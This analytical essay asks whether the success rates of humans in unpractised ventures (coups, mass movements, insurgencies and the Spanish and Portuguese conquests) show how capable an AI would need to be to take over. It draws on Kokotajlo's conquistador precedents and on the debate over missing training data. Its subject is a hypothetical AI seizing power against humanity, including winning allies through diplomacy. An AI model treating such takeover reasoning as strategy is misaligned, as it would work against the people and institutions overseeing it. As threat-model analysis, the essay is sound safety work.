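# Human success rates in novel high-stakes situations as the bar for AI danger

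## Why would human success rates matter to the question of AI danger?

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over humanity's future against its will. Whether this could happen depends partly on how capable the AI would have to be, and researchers disagree widely about that. Some argue that seizing power or winning a war offers so little to learn from that only an AI far more capable than humans could do it, if any could. Others answer that humans also attempt these things, usually without having done them before, and some succeed. Their success rates are partly known, because scholars have counted coups, wars and new firms. These counts offer one way to estimate the bar for AI danger, which is the level of ability at which an AI acting against human interests would be dangerous on a large scale.

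### The argument from missing practice

AI companies are trying to hand AI research over to AI. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark (2026) put the chance at 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involved. Many people infer that superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best humans at practically every kind of thinking, would soon follow. The scenario *AI 2027* allows about a year between the full automation of coding and superintelligence. Tom Reed (2026) rejects the inference in *The Goodhart Singularity*, the fullest recent statement of the sceptical case.

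Reed first argues that an AI gets good at the particular tasks it has practised, and that skill at one transfers little to others. A model could therefore outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without being close to able to practise law. He points to Mechanize, a company that builds practice tasks for AI models, where one engineer spends a week on an exercise that fixes one observed failure. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes the same industry in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, where he says that each skill takes hundreds of human experts, including specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files.

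Reed adds that most tasks lack material for practice. The internet holds a vast amount of writing about negotiation, war and business, but it is description, commentary and advice rather than a record of the steps people took. Programming is the exception, because the code that programmers store on sites such as GitHub is the work itself. Reed writes that there is "no Github for closing a Series B" (a start-up's second large round of investment) or for winning a knife fight. Training a model on writing about such tasks is like training a chess program on commentary without showing it any games.

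The usual reply is that future systems will need far less data. Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves per example or trial. A teenager learning to drive has high sample efficiency, needing only about 20 hours of practice. Dwarkesh, who uses this example, estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand times as much data for their self-driving cars, even counting the teenager's sixteen earlier years of physical experience. He puts the gap for language at close to a million-fold, but the low end of his own figures (about 200 million words for a person by adulthood, against tens of trillions for a model in training) gives a gap nearer fifty thousand-fold.

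*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* disputes such comparisons, arguing that a figure for sample efficiency means little unless we know what the learner already knew. It cites a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who masked the visual cues that tell players of a simple video game which things are objects and what they do. People took under 2 minutes to finish the ordinary version and more than 20 to finish the masked one.

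Reed's answer does not depend on who is right about the size of the gap, because a learner that gets a thousand times as much out of each example still learns nothing if there are no relevant examples.

Reed gives two reasons to doubt that a company could simulate what it lacks. The first is that a system practising inside a data centre has to judge its progress by some test, and tests mislead. On SWE-bench, a standard test of repairing software, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that AI graders accept. An AI that trains against such scores runs into Goodhart's law, which gives the essay its title: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The second reason, which is more speculative and which Reed credits to the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that some information does not exist until people act. For example, nobody can look up what customers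 will pay for a product that nobody has yet offered them. Reed illustrates this with the board game Twilight Imperium. He spends weeks preparing for each twelve-hour game, but by about the fifth minute his plan no longer predicts anything. He expects much the same to happen to a superintelligence when it first leaves its data centre.

In Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, published in late 2023, Timothy B. Lee argued that knowledge matters at least as much as computing power for most important tasks, and that people gain new knowledge through slow trial and error in the physical world. In a reply to readers, Lee added that every simulation rests on simplifying assumptions that only a physical test can check. One reader objected that engineers build skyscrapers with new designs without first seeing a few collapse. The 2026 paper *The Evolutionary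 Origin of Values* similarly argues that extra reasoning brings diminishing returns in real-world domains, and that the recent jump in AI came from absorbing knowledge humans had already written down.

The research organisation Forethought takes the other side in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). It argues that a network trained on chess transfers poorly to Go, but the learning procedure that produced it can master both games. The human learning procedure evolved for hunting on the savanna, yet it can also learn string theory. If automated researchers found a procedure as sample-efficient as the human one, an AI using it could learn unfamiliar work as it came up, from as little data as a person needs. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) supports both sides of the dispute. It says that no model can learn from data that do not exist, but also that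 a system that adapted quickly without losing what it knew would have manageable data needs.

Reed considers this possibility and doubts that anyone could tell a good learning procedure from a bad one without testing them on varied real problems. Forethought thinks digital tasks are varied enough. It suggests developing the procedure on some of them, checking it on very different ones and on a few real problems, and repeating the process. Neither cites a result that settles the matter.

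Forethought also proposes collecting the missing records for ordinary jobs by having a thousand people per job wear cameras for four months, which would yield about 300 years of experience. That might work for accountants, but there aren't a thousand practising coup leaders to film, so Reed's point about absent data still holds for the ventures that matter most to takeover.

### The reply from human beginners

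The simplest reply to Reed is that even if an AI would have no training data for seizing a state or founding a company, the people who do these things have none either. A colonel planning a first coup has no step-by-step records of complete coups to practise on, and a first-time founder has never closed a Series B, yet some of them succeed. So a lack of training data does not by itself make an undertaking impossible, and an AI might need only what the successful humans had.

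Reed does not fully address this reply, because he is answering a different question. He concludes that automated research will not quickly yield superintelligence in every field. He thinks superintelligence is possible, but expects it to come through laborious use in the real economy. He also calls his claim about missing data partly a guess, and warns readers at the outset about bombast. He discusses whether an AI would have to be superintelligent to do great harm mostly in asides, such as the remark that the lack of data "may save us all".

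A sceptic can still reasonably reply that people may succeed in new ventures because they have already practised many of the parts. The colonel has spent twenty years giving orders, judging which fellow officers would follow them, and watching superiors gain and lose power. The founder has sold things, hired people and caught some of them lying. An AI may have read about all of this without having practised any of it. If practice explains human success, an AI would need much more than human-level cleverness on paper to match the human record.

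The reply is also incomplete without an estimate of how often beginners succeed. If half of all first attempts at a coup succeeded, a planner of human ability would be a serious threat. If one in a thousand did, the same planner would mostly endanger itself, unless it could try many times or its failures did great damage.

Such a share is a base rate, the proportion of past cases of a given kind that ended in a given way. If 48 of the last 100 candidates at a driving-test centre passed, the base rate is 48%, which is a sensible first guess at the next candidate's chance of passing if one knows nothing else about her. Knowing more makes it harder to decide which past cases to use. An insurer estimating the odds that a nineteen-year-old will crash this year could look at all drivers, all teenagers, or teenagers who drive the same model of car, and each choice gives a different number. The set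 of past cases chosen as comparable is called the reference class, and there is no way to calculate which one to use.

It is hard to choose a reference class for AI. Coups, conquests, wars of choice and new companies each resemble an AI's bid for power in some respects, but humans made all of these attempts. People also tend to make such attempts when the odds look good, so their success rates may overstate their ability.

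### What makes a situation new

A situation is novel when the actor has little or no experience with close precedents, so novelty comes in degrees. Novelty also has different sources, and a remedy for one may be useless for another.

Some situations are new only to the actor. The teenage driver and the first-time founder can learn from instruction, advisers and reading because other people have done the same thing many times. In such situations, an AI system that has read much of what humans have published might start ahead of a human beginner, unless Reed is right that reading about a task does little to help with doing it.

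Other situations are new to everyone, so no one can give advice from experience. Understanding AI recounts that Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials in search of a good filament for the first practical light bulb. But materials do not change their behaviour to thwart the experimenter. A filament that burns out in one test will burn out again in the next, so each trial narrows the search.

Forethought expects AI to be at a disadvantage in learning new techniques, at least early on. Today's models learned about the Transformer, the network design behind them, from millions of posts, tutorials and programs, but there would be almost nothing to read about a technique that an AI had just invented. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a stronger claim in the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. He imagines a language model that is trained on text with all linear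 algebra removed and then given the textbooks. He predicts that it could not build on them, because its internal settings stay fixed while it reads, so it would never become familiar with the subject. Nobody had run the experiment when he proposed it. A commenter replied that models may need little learning of that depth, since training has already taught them so much.

An adapting opponent also creates novelty. A general who has fought ten wars may still face something new in the eleventh, because the enemy has studied the first ten. Lee quotes the military saying that no plan survives contact with the enemy, and Reed's trouble with Twilight Imperium is another example. More data about the past help less against an opponent than against nature, and may even mislead, because the opponent can exploit habits that used to work. But both sides face surprises, since a defender who has never met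 this attacker also has to improvise.

The ventures at issue differ in how new they are and whether people oppose them. A coup is often new to the plotters, though the world has seen hundreds, and the plotters face people who are trying to work out what is going on. The first atomic bomb was new to everyone, but its builders worked with materials that could not act against them. A high success rate for new machines would therefore be poor evidence of how often coups succeed.

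### Where the bar might lie

Three positions are open on how able a dangerous AI would have to be.

1. An AI would have to adapt to unfamiliar situations far better than any human does before it could be dangerous on a large scale.

2. An AI would be dangerous on a large scale once it matched capable human planners.

3. An AI could be dangerous on a large scale while still less able than capable human planners.

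If capable people often seize power without practice, it is hard to argue that an AI would need to be far more capable than they are to do the same. If people almost never succeed, an AI that only matched them would have little chance of succeeding on any one attempt. Whether a weaker system could be dangerous depends less on how often attempts succeed than on how much the failed ones harm everyone else, which success rates don't measure.

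## How often do coups, revolutions and insurgencies succeed?

Scholars have counted coups more carefully than any other way of seizing power, and about half of the attempts they counted succeeded. Nonviolent mass movements did about as well over the twentieth century, but much worse since 2010. Armed groups outside the state usually lost. These rates are hard to compare because each scholar had to decide what counted as an attempt and as a success, and those decisions change the rates a good deal.

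### How scholars count coups

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the country's sitting leader. This definition is widely used and does not require violence. Most coup attempts are bloodless.

Each part of the definition excludes some events. When some Nepalese police revolted against their officers over bad food, they did not challenge the prime minister, so Powell and Thyne call it a mutiny. The Tanzanian army drove Idi Amin out of Uganda in 1979, but that was not a coup because foreigners removed him. The overthrow of Iran's prime minister Mosaddeq in 1953 does count because Iranians carried it out, even though it would probably not have happened without the CIA. Powell and Thyne also exclude plots that never led to an open attempt, partly because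 governments sometimes invent plots to justify repression.

Powell and Thyne count a coup attempt as successful if the plotters seize power and hold it for at least seven days, so the Soviet officials who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed. They concede that a week is somewhat arbitrary. They considered judging success by whether the plotters installed a government of their choice, but some plotters don't want to govern. The leaders of the 2005 coup in Mauritania, for example, held elections and barred soldiers from standing. It's also impossible to check what plotters privately wanted, since almost all of them say they acted for freedom and democracy.

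Powell and Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. They took 1,259 alleged coups from 14 earlier lists, checked them against newspapers and other records, and kept 450. The rejected cases included 171 with no evidence that anything had happened, 167 in which nobody had openly challenged the leader, and 153 that were fighting by insurgents. They then added seven new cases.

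The success rate is similar in most regions, from 46% in the Middle East to 56% in Asia. Europe's rate is 33%, but that is based on only twelve attempts. More has changed over time. Attempts peaked in the mid-1960s and then became rarer, but 12 of the 18 made between 2003 and 2010 succeeded.

Powell and Thyne have continued to update their list. By the end of 2023 it held 491 coup attempts, of which 245 had succeeded, still almost exactly half. In late August 2026 they provisionally added an attempt in Niger and announced that they would soon substantially revise the whole list.

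### Why a second count differs

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois has a longer list, covering 1945 to early 2026. It includes 472 successful coups (which the Center calls "realized"), 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies that the authorities stopped at the planning stage. The success rate is 54% without the conspiracies and 41% if they are counted as failures.

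The Cline Center (2022) covers more years than Powell and Thyne (2011), but it also defines coups more broadly. It counts organised efforts to remove a national government's leader suddenly and irregularly, as well as efforts to displace the leadership of another branch of government. This definition includes popular revolts, rebel attacks, coups driven by a foreign power, and self-coups, in which a sitting leader illegally seizes extra powers. The Cline Center classes the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as both a self-coup and a coup by dissidents. Powell and Thyne excluded 52 self-coups and 43 popular protests.

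The two teams also judge success differently. *List of coups and coup attempts*, an unfinished draft by the Wikipedia editor SamuelRiv, quotes an older Cline codebook, under which a coup is "realized" if it removes the leader or ends the leader's ability to govern, even if the plotters never take over the state. In April 2002, Venezuelan officers removed President Hugo Chávez, who was back in office about two days later. The Cline researchers list two successful coups on consecutive days, one that removed Chávez and one that brought him back, whereas the officers' coup fails the seven-day test.

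The Cline Center also keeps adding events from past years to its list. The 2023 version of the *Cline Center Coup d'État Project Dataset* (Peyton, Bajjalieh, Shalmon and colleagues) contained 981 events, and the February 2026 version contains 1,161. At least 113 of the 180 additions came from other scholars' lists, including 66 events that Powell and Thyne had discarded.

Two teams with very different rules both found that about half of coup attempts succeed. Their agreement is only partly reassuring, because the Cline researchers included Powell and Thyne's data, along with the cases Powell and Thyne had rejected. Neither team can count plots that nobody discovered or that the plotters quietly dropped.

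### Differences between countries, and between first and later coups

Coup success rates vary widely between countries. In Powell and Thyne's data up to 2023, Haiti had nine successes in 13 attempts, while Venezuela had none in 13. Thailand and Syria each had eight in 12, Bolivia had 11 in 23, and Argentina had seven in 20.

Some of this could be luck. If every attempt had a 50% chance of success, a country with 13 attempts would see nine or more successes about 13% of the time, so Haiti may not be unusual. But 13 failures in a row would happen only about once in 8,000 times, so something about Venezuela made coups much harder there. A Venezuelan officer who assumed his chance of success matched the world average would have badly overestimated it.

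If plotters learn from earlier attempts in their own country, a country's first coup attempt should succeed less often than later ones. Powell and Thyne do not report success rates separately for first and later attempts. They found 457 attempts in 94 countries since 1950, so at least 363 followed an earlier attempt in the same country.

Their data allow an indirect check. Eleven of the countries with the most coups had 154 attempts up to 2023, of which 68 (44%) succeeded. In the rest of the world, where first attempts make up a larger share, 53% succeeded. Venezuela accounts for almost half of the gap, since the rate in the other ten countries was 48%. So plotters in countries with a long history of coups do no better than plotters elsewhere, and perhaps slightly worse.

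This is only weak evidence that experience doesn't help, because governments learn too. A ruler who took power in a coup knows how coups are carried out and can choose the palace guard accordingly. If both sides learn at about the same speed, the success rate stays the same.

### Niger in August 2026

Niger has recently had one successful coup and one failed one. In 2023 General Abdourahamane Tchiani, the commander of the presidential guard, overthrew the president. On 29 August 2026 some of Tchiani's soldiers rebelled against him. According to ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger’s ruling junta* (2026), young soldiers fought loyal forces for most of a day around the capital's main airport and near the presidential palace. The mutineers outnumbered the presidential guard that came to retake the air base. But Russian troops joined the government's side, and the loyalists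 killed or arrested dozens of the mutineers.

In allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), the coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou attributes the attempt to anger among junior officers and frontline soldiers. They were bearing the burden of a war against jihadists that Tchiani had promised to fight better than his predecessor. Dubawa's *Africa's coup map* reports that the soldiers behind a failed coup in Benin in December 2025 similarly complained of worsening security and the neglect of troops killed in the line of duty.

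The events in Niger may not have been a coup attempt. Journal du Mali's *Niger : la mutinerie qui a visé le cœur du pouvoir* (2026) noted three days later that public evidence did not yet show an organised plan to take power. If there was no such plan, the events were a mutiny under Powell and Thyne's rules, and their count would include one fewer failure.

### Mass movements

The best-known figures for mass movements come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the American political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. They compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Each had at least 1,000 participants and aimed to bring down a government, drive out an occupier, or secede. They sorted the campaigns by whether their main methods were violent, and counted a campaign as a success if it fully achieved its stated aim within a year of its peak and clearly contributed to the result.

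By this test, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded and 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan explain the gap mainly by how many people took part. The average nonviolent campaign had more than 200,000 members, about 150,000 more than the average violent one. Campaigns for secession did worse, with only four of the 41 violent ones succeeding and none of the few nonviolent ones.

The two lists come from different sources, which is a reason for caution about the gap. Most of the violent campaigns came from existing lists of wars, which generally require at least 1,000 battle deaths. The nonviolent ones came from histories of civil resistance, which Chenoweth and Stephan checked with experts. Histories rarely include protest movements that police broke up in the first week. Both rates therefore describe movements that had already grown large, and someone just starting one must have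 a lower chance of success.

Success has also become rarer. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth extended the data to 628 campaigns up to 2019. The success rate of nonviolent campaigns reached 65% in the 1990s but fell below 34% after 2010, while the rate for violent campaigns fell to 8%. Chenoweth points out that nonviolent campaigns had shrunk, from an average peak of 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010. Governments had also studied earlier revolutions and become better at containing new ones. An activist in 2011 who relied on the record of the 1990s would have estimated the chance of success at about twice the actual rate.

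### Insurgents and terrorist groups

An insurgency is a long armed struggle against a government by people outside it. Ben Connable and Martin Libicki studied how these struggles end in RAND's *How Insurgencies End* (2010). According to Fabius Maximus' *A look at the history of victories over insurgents* (2010), Libicki updated an existing list of conflicts to 2008 and removed 51 coups and spontaneous uprisings, leaving 89 conflicts.

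According to a news report reposted on the blog Feral Jundi, governments won 28 of the 89 insurgencies, insurgents won 26, 19 had mixed results and 16 were still going on. Of the 73 that had ended, governments won 38% and insurgents won 36%. Insurgents won or got a mixed result in 62%. Every conflict on the list had killed at least 1,000 people, so these insurgents had all survived long enough to fight a sizable war.

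That may be part of why 36% is higher than Chenoweth and Stephan's 26% for violent campaigns. Connable and Libicki also had no one-year limit and left out struggles that were still undecided. If we count those as not won, the insurgents' rate falls to 29%.

RAND found that losing a foreign state's backing cripples an insurgency, which then typically loses. Fabius Maximus reports that governments that received foreign troops or air strikes won no more often than those that received no significant help, though their wars were more likely to end in a mixed settlement. The help may still have made a difference, since governments are more likely to ask for foreign troops when they are already in trouble.

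Terrorist groups have done much worse. *How Terrorist Groups End* (Jones and Libicki, 2008), a RAND study, covers 648 groups that were active at some time between 1968 and 2006. Of these, 268 had ended, 136 had splintered and 244 were still active (ASIS International, *The End of Terror*, 2013). Of the groups that had ended, 43% joined the political process, and 40% collapsed because police or intelligence agencies arrested or killed key members. Armies defeated 7%, and only 10% stopped because they had won. That is about 27 groups, or 4% of all 648.

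The 10% figure may understate what the groups achieved, because some of the 43% that went into politics did so after a deal that gave them part of what they wanted. Such deals were more common when a group's aims were narrow. Kahn (2024) suggests a reason why studies of terrorism reach such different conclusions. Some measure whether a group reached its final goals, while others measure whether it had successes along the way, such as gaining recruits and publicity.

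The political scientist Max Abrahms looked only at final goals. Middle East Forum's *The Limits of Terrorism* summarises his study of the 28 groups that the US State Department had designated as terrorist since 2001. The groups had 42 political goals and achieved three (7%), two of which were Hezbollah's. Abrahms wanted to correct earlier writers who had generalised from a few famous victories, but his own sample may understate success, because a group that won and disbanded before 2001 would not be on the State Department's list.

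### Comparing insiders, movements and armed outsiders

| Who tried | Cases | What counted as success | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| State insiders: coups (Powell and Thyne) | 457 attempts, 1950–2010 | Seizing power and holding it for at least seven days | 50% |
| Mostly insiders: coups, widely defined (Cline Center) | 880 attempts, 1945–early 2026, without conspiracies | Removing the targeted leader or ending the leader's ability to govern | 54% |
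| Nonviolent mass movements (Chenoweth and Stephan) | Nonviolent campaigns among 323, 1900–2006 | Fully reaching the stated aim within a year of the campaign's peak, partly because of the campaign | 53% |
| Violent campaigns (Chenoweth and Stephan) | Violent campaigns among the same 323 | The same | 26% |
| Insurgents (RAND) | 73 insurgencies that had ended by 2008 | An outright win for the insurgents, as opposed to a mixed result or a government win | 36% |
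| Terrorist groups (Jones and Libicki) | 268 groups that ended, 1968–2006 | Ending because the group had won | 10% |
| Terrorist groups (Abrahms) | 42 goals of 28 groups | Achieving the goal | 7% |

Insiders do better than armed outsiders by every count, but some of the difference comes from when the counting starts. Powell and Thyne start at the first open move, after the plotters have recruited allies and judged the moment right. Connable and Libicki start once a thousand people have died. Jones and Libicki included groups of every size, so their list has many tiny ones that never had much chance. They found that more than a quarter of groups with over 10,000 members won, while victory was rare for groups with fewer than 1,000. The success rate for coups would also fall if it included every small group of officers who seriously discussed one.

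Some tests of success are also harder to pass than others. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the junta holds power for a week. The Cline researchers have a special category for coups in which members of the old regime remove the new leaders within a month, so a junta can pass the seven-day test and still lose power by the third week. An insurgent movement that wants independence has to get a state to give up territory permanently.

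Even so, these differences probably do not explain the whole gap between 50% and 10%. A general who commands the palace guard already controls some of the force that decides the outcome, whereas a terrorist group has to build its force while the police hunt its members. Tchiani held such a post in Niger in 2023, but the soldiers who rose against him three years later did not.

None of these scholars measured how clever or well prepared the planners were, so we can't tell from the rates how much a better plan would have helped, or whether an AI as able as Tchiani would have made any progress without his post.

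### How new were these ventures to the people who tried them?

Most people who lead a coup have probably never led one before. Jerry Rawlings, an air force officer in Ghana, was an exception. He failed in his first attempt in May 1979 and went to prison. Other soldiers freed him three weeks later and he took power, then he seized it again at the end of 1981. Powell and Thyne record only the place, date and outcome of each attempt, so their data can't show how common repeat attempts are.

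Most coups are over within days, so their leaders also have little time to learn during the attempt. Coups are therefore the closest thing in these data to a test of whether people can seize power without having practised it, and about half of attempts succeed. This success rate counts against the view that lack of practice makes seizing power nearly impossible.

The sceptics' best explanation is still that career officers have already practised most parts of a coup. The low success rate of outsiders fits this explanation, but it fits equally well with the idea that practice matters little and insiders win because they have troops. Distinguishing the two would require cases of people who had troops but not experience, or the reverse, and none of these studies sorts its cases that way.

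Mass movements require less of their participants, because anyone can join a march. The organisers have usually never brought down a government, but they can learn from people who have. Members of Otpor, the student movement that helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia in 2000, later trained activists in Georgia and Ukraine before the revolutions there. But even good advice is of little use unless large numbers of people turn out.

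Insurgents may start as complete beginners, but RAND estimates that the average modern insurgency lasts about ten years, so the commanders who win have typically had years of practice by then. Their victories are evidence that people can learn to win a war while fighting it, but we can infer little from them about winning at the first try. The learning doesn't favour the insurgents on balance, since the government's chances rise slightly as the war goes on.

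Taking over a state is also a smaller task than an AI takeover. After a successful coup, most judges, tax collectors and police officers keep doing their jobs under the new rulers, who control only one of nearly two hundred countries. No one on these lists was trying to control every country.

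## Do the Spanish and Portuguese conquests show that small forces can win in unknown lands?

Most successful coup plotters start inside the state with troops already under their command. Some conquerors of the early sixteenth century, by contrast, arrived from abroad with a few hundred men and little idea of what they would find, yet brought down empires within a few years. Their victories prove that small forces can win in unknown lands, but we can't tell how often they do, because nobody has properly counted the expeditions that failed. The winners also had more local help and more relevant experience than in the popular story.

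### Kokotajlo's argument

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo brought these conquests into the debate about AI in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). He argued that an AI would not need godlike abilities, or more power than the rest of the world combined, to take over.

His three examples are Hernán Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque. Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later he held the capital of an empire of several million people. Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took its emperor hostage at their first meeting. From 1506, Albuquerque captured ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, so that Portugal could control the trade there.

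Kokotajlo says all three had a tiny share of the resources of the places they attacked, and knew very little about them. They had better technology and more cunning than their opponents, but not hugely so, and they fought among themselves. He infers that an AI with similarly modest advantages might take over if circumstances were mildly favourable. In a talk published as *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes conquest as largely a matter of diplomacy, in which an invader persuades some people to obey and each victory brings in allies for the next battle.

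### The Mexican campaign

Diego de Velázquez, the governor of Cuba, chose Cortés to explore the Mexican coast, then changed his mind. Cortés sailed anyway. He landed in April 1519 and marched inland, fighting some peoples and allying with others who resented Aztec rule. His most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a city-state the Aztecs had never conquered. In November he reached the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, an island city of perhaps 200,000 people. The emperor Montezuma housed the Spaniards in a palace, and they later took him prisoner.

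In 1520 Velázquez sent Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés, with a force about twice the size of Cortés's. Cortés left 200 men in the capital, surprised Narváez near the coast and took the defeated soldiers into his army. But the men he had left behind massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. On 30 June the Spaniards had to fight their way out. Brian Geeslin, writing for Warfare History Network, says they lost about 430 men and all their cannon, leaving about 440 men. The American Historical Association's *Some Interpretive Ideas* puts the loss higher, at two thirds of the men.

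The survivors took refuge in Tlaxcala while smallpox spread through the region. Cortés returned with a much larger army and 13 boats that a Spanish shipbuilder had made for the lake around Tenochtitlan. The siege began on 26 May 1521, and the city fell on 13 August.

### How small was the force that won?

Cortés's first 500 men were only a fraction of the Spaniards who took part. In *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, the historian Matthew Restall writes that between 2,600 and 3,000 Spaniards landed during the war and about two thirds of them died. The 980 Spaniards present when Tenochtitlan fell made up about 0.5% of the attackers.

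Kokotajlo's own figures for the final assault are similar: about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 allies against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. All such numbers are rough. HistoryNet warns that the conquistadors exaggerated their deeds because they hoped for land and money from the Crown.

Many historians now give the Spaniards' Indigenous allies most of the credit. David Carballo, writing for Oxford University Press (2021), calls the story of 500 Spaniards toppling an empire a "blatant falsehood". Ross Hassig, in *Mexico and the Spanish conquest*, concludes that some Indians defeated others and that the Spaniards turned this to their advantage.

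This doesn't refute Kokotajlo, since winning allies is the skill he emphasises. But it is unclear who was using whom. On Restall's account, the Spaniards were one small faction in a war that the Tlaxcalans led for their own reasons. If so, Cortés did less than it seems, although that makes it more surprising that the Spaniards ended up in charge.

Cortés also couldn't count on his allies. Hassig describes how, after the Spanish fled Tenochtitlan, the Tlaxcalan general Xicotencatl urged his rulers not to renew the alliance. They overruled him. Cortés had only a few hundred battered men left, so he would probably have been defeated if they had agreed.

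Spanish control spread slowly after 1521. The American Historical Association says that conquering the rest of what is now Mexico took until the end of the century, and that Aztec nobles were still governing Mexico City under a Spanish viceroy in 1620. A commenter on Kokotajlo's follow-up post, *predictions questions about conquistadors*, denied that Cortés had conquered Mexico in any ordinary sense. Kokotajlo replied that the important moment is when the losers miss their last realistic chance to drive the invaders out, which may be long before the invaders control everything. That seems like the right test for a takeover, but it is hard to say when that chance passed in Mexico.

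### How large was the advantage in weapons?

After reading a long history of both American conquests, Kokotajlo ranked horses as the Spaniards' most important technology in Mexico, followed by steel armour, steel weapons and guns. He thought the boats on the lake might have been indispensable. He also noted that plenty of Spaniards died in battle, and that many gave up their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

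Even so, the Spanish advantage in Mexico was probably more than "modest". The Aztecs had no iron and had never seen a horse, and by Kokotajlo's account they never quite learned to use pikes against cavalry. The Portuguese advantage in the Indian Ocean was closer to modest, because Albuquerque's enemies had gunpowder and sometimes more cannons than he did. But the Portuguese had better ships, which suited his goal of seizing and holding ports.

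### Were the conquerors beginners?

Kokotajlo doubts that equipment alone explains the victories. He imagines Cortés giving all his weapons to 500 local warriors, training them and leaving, and doubts they would have taken over Mexico. He thinks the Spaniards' other advantage was cunning, which came from experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands and colonised parts of the Caribbean. The Portuguese had spent more than a century seizing ports and building forts around Africa.

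Pizarro had the most experience to learn from, both Cortés's and his own. He consulted Cortés beforehand and used a similar strategy, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs. Kokotajlo thinks Pizarro probably couldn't have won without knowing about the earlier conquests. According to History Hit's *Who Were the Conquistadors?*, Pizarro had also made two failed expeditions to Peru before the one that succeeded.

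The conquests are therefore weaker evidence against Reed's argument about lack of practice than they first appear. The conquerors knew little about the countries they entered, but they or their countrymen knew a good deal about this kind of venture. Kokotajlo accepts that no AI would have experience of taking over the world and suggests that greater intelligence might bring the same benefits as experience, but the conquests provide no evidence on whether it would.

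Cortés fits the theory less well. He spent fifteen years in the Caribbean and worked there as a notary and as the governor's secretary. Restall says he joined no expeditions of conquest in those years, though older accounts place him in the conquest of Cuba. Restall also calls him a man of "ordinary abilities". If Restall is right, a near-beginner with more experienced people around him won the most famous of these victories.

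### How much did disease matter?

Several readers, including the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, objected that Kokotajlo had neglected disease. An epidemic can kill leaders and leave the survivors unable to organise, as well as reduce the number of defenders. Kokotajlo added a caveat restricting his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories.

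Kokotajlo's best argument is that Cortés ruled Mexico through the captive emperor for several months before smallpox arrived. The disease then struck Tlaxcala as well as the Aztecs, so it weakened both sides. Kokotajlo concluded that Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of winning without smallpox, and possibly more than 50%.

That argument fails if Cortés never ruled through Montezuma. Restall thinks Montezuma was in control for almost all of the 235 days the Spaniards spent in the city before open war. He points out that no Spanish document survives from those months, although Cortés was a former notary and the expedition had legal reasons to keep records. The reviewer replies that several witnesses, some hostile to Cortés, said Montezuma had accepted the Spanish king as his overlord. But Montezuma could have made a polite speech of submission and still been in charge. If he was,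 Cortés had won much less before the epidemic than Kokotajlo assumes.

Kokotajlo scored himself on this question using a nineteenth-century history by William Prescott. Many historians have since tried to free the subject from Prescott's influence, as Dyck (2024) discusses in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*. Kokotajlo had asked for better books, and he found some of the newer ones at least as slanted as Prescott's.

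Before Pizarro arrived in Peru, an epidemic had swept through the Inca empire and helped start a civil war. Kokotajlo argues that Pizarro would have done just as well against a smaller population in a civil war that had some other cause. That is plausible, but his victory would still have depended on a civil war he did nothing to cause. Epidemics played no part in Albuquerque's success, so his campaign is the clearest evidence that Europeans could win without them. But he took ports, not empires, so it can't show that a small force could have overthrown the Aztecs or Incas without an epidemic.

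### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denies that he picked his cases for their success. He argues that three such victories by people from one small region within a few decades can't be a coincidence. He had also predicted a third case from the first two, and quickly found Albuquerque. He says the conquistadors did not have many failures for each success, because the Americas had no other empires as large as the Aztec and Inca ones and there was only one Indian Ocean.

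The coincidence argument is a good one. It suggests that something more than luck favoured the Iberians. The successful prediction is weaker evidence, because he was looking for another conqueror who had won. A search for everyone who had tried would also have turned up expeditions like these:

| Leader and destination | Size | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Francisco Hernández de Córdoba, Yucatán, 1517 | About 110 men | Maya warriors killed about half of them, and Hernández de Córdoba died of his wounds |
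| Juan Ponce de León, Florida, 1521 | About 200 people | Local fighters fatally wounded Ponce de León, and the rest left |
| Pánfilo de Narváez, Florida, 1528 | About 400 landed | Four survivors remained eight years later |
| Hernando de Soto, Florida and the interior, 1539–1543 | More than 600 men | De Soto died of fever, and about half of his men reached Mexico |

The figures for Narváez come from Christians Read's *Panfilo de Narvaez* (2019), which says that he meant to conquer everything from Florida to Texas.

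Narváez had helped to conquer Cuba, and de Soto had been one of Pizarro's captains in Peru, but their experience was evidently not enough to save their expeditions. Neither man found a rich empire like those Cortés and Pizarro had found, with a capital to seize, an emperor to capture and subjects ready to rebel.

The Portuguese had failures too. Kokotajlo dates the completion of Albuquerque's plan to 1513, but that year Albuquerque attacked Aden, the port near the mouth of the Red Sea, and could not take it. The commenter who disputed the word "conquest" added that the Portuguese achieved nothing of note in Japan and even less in China.

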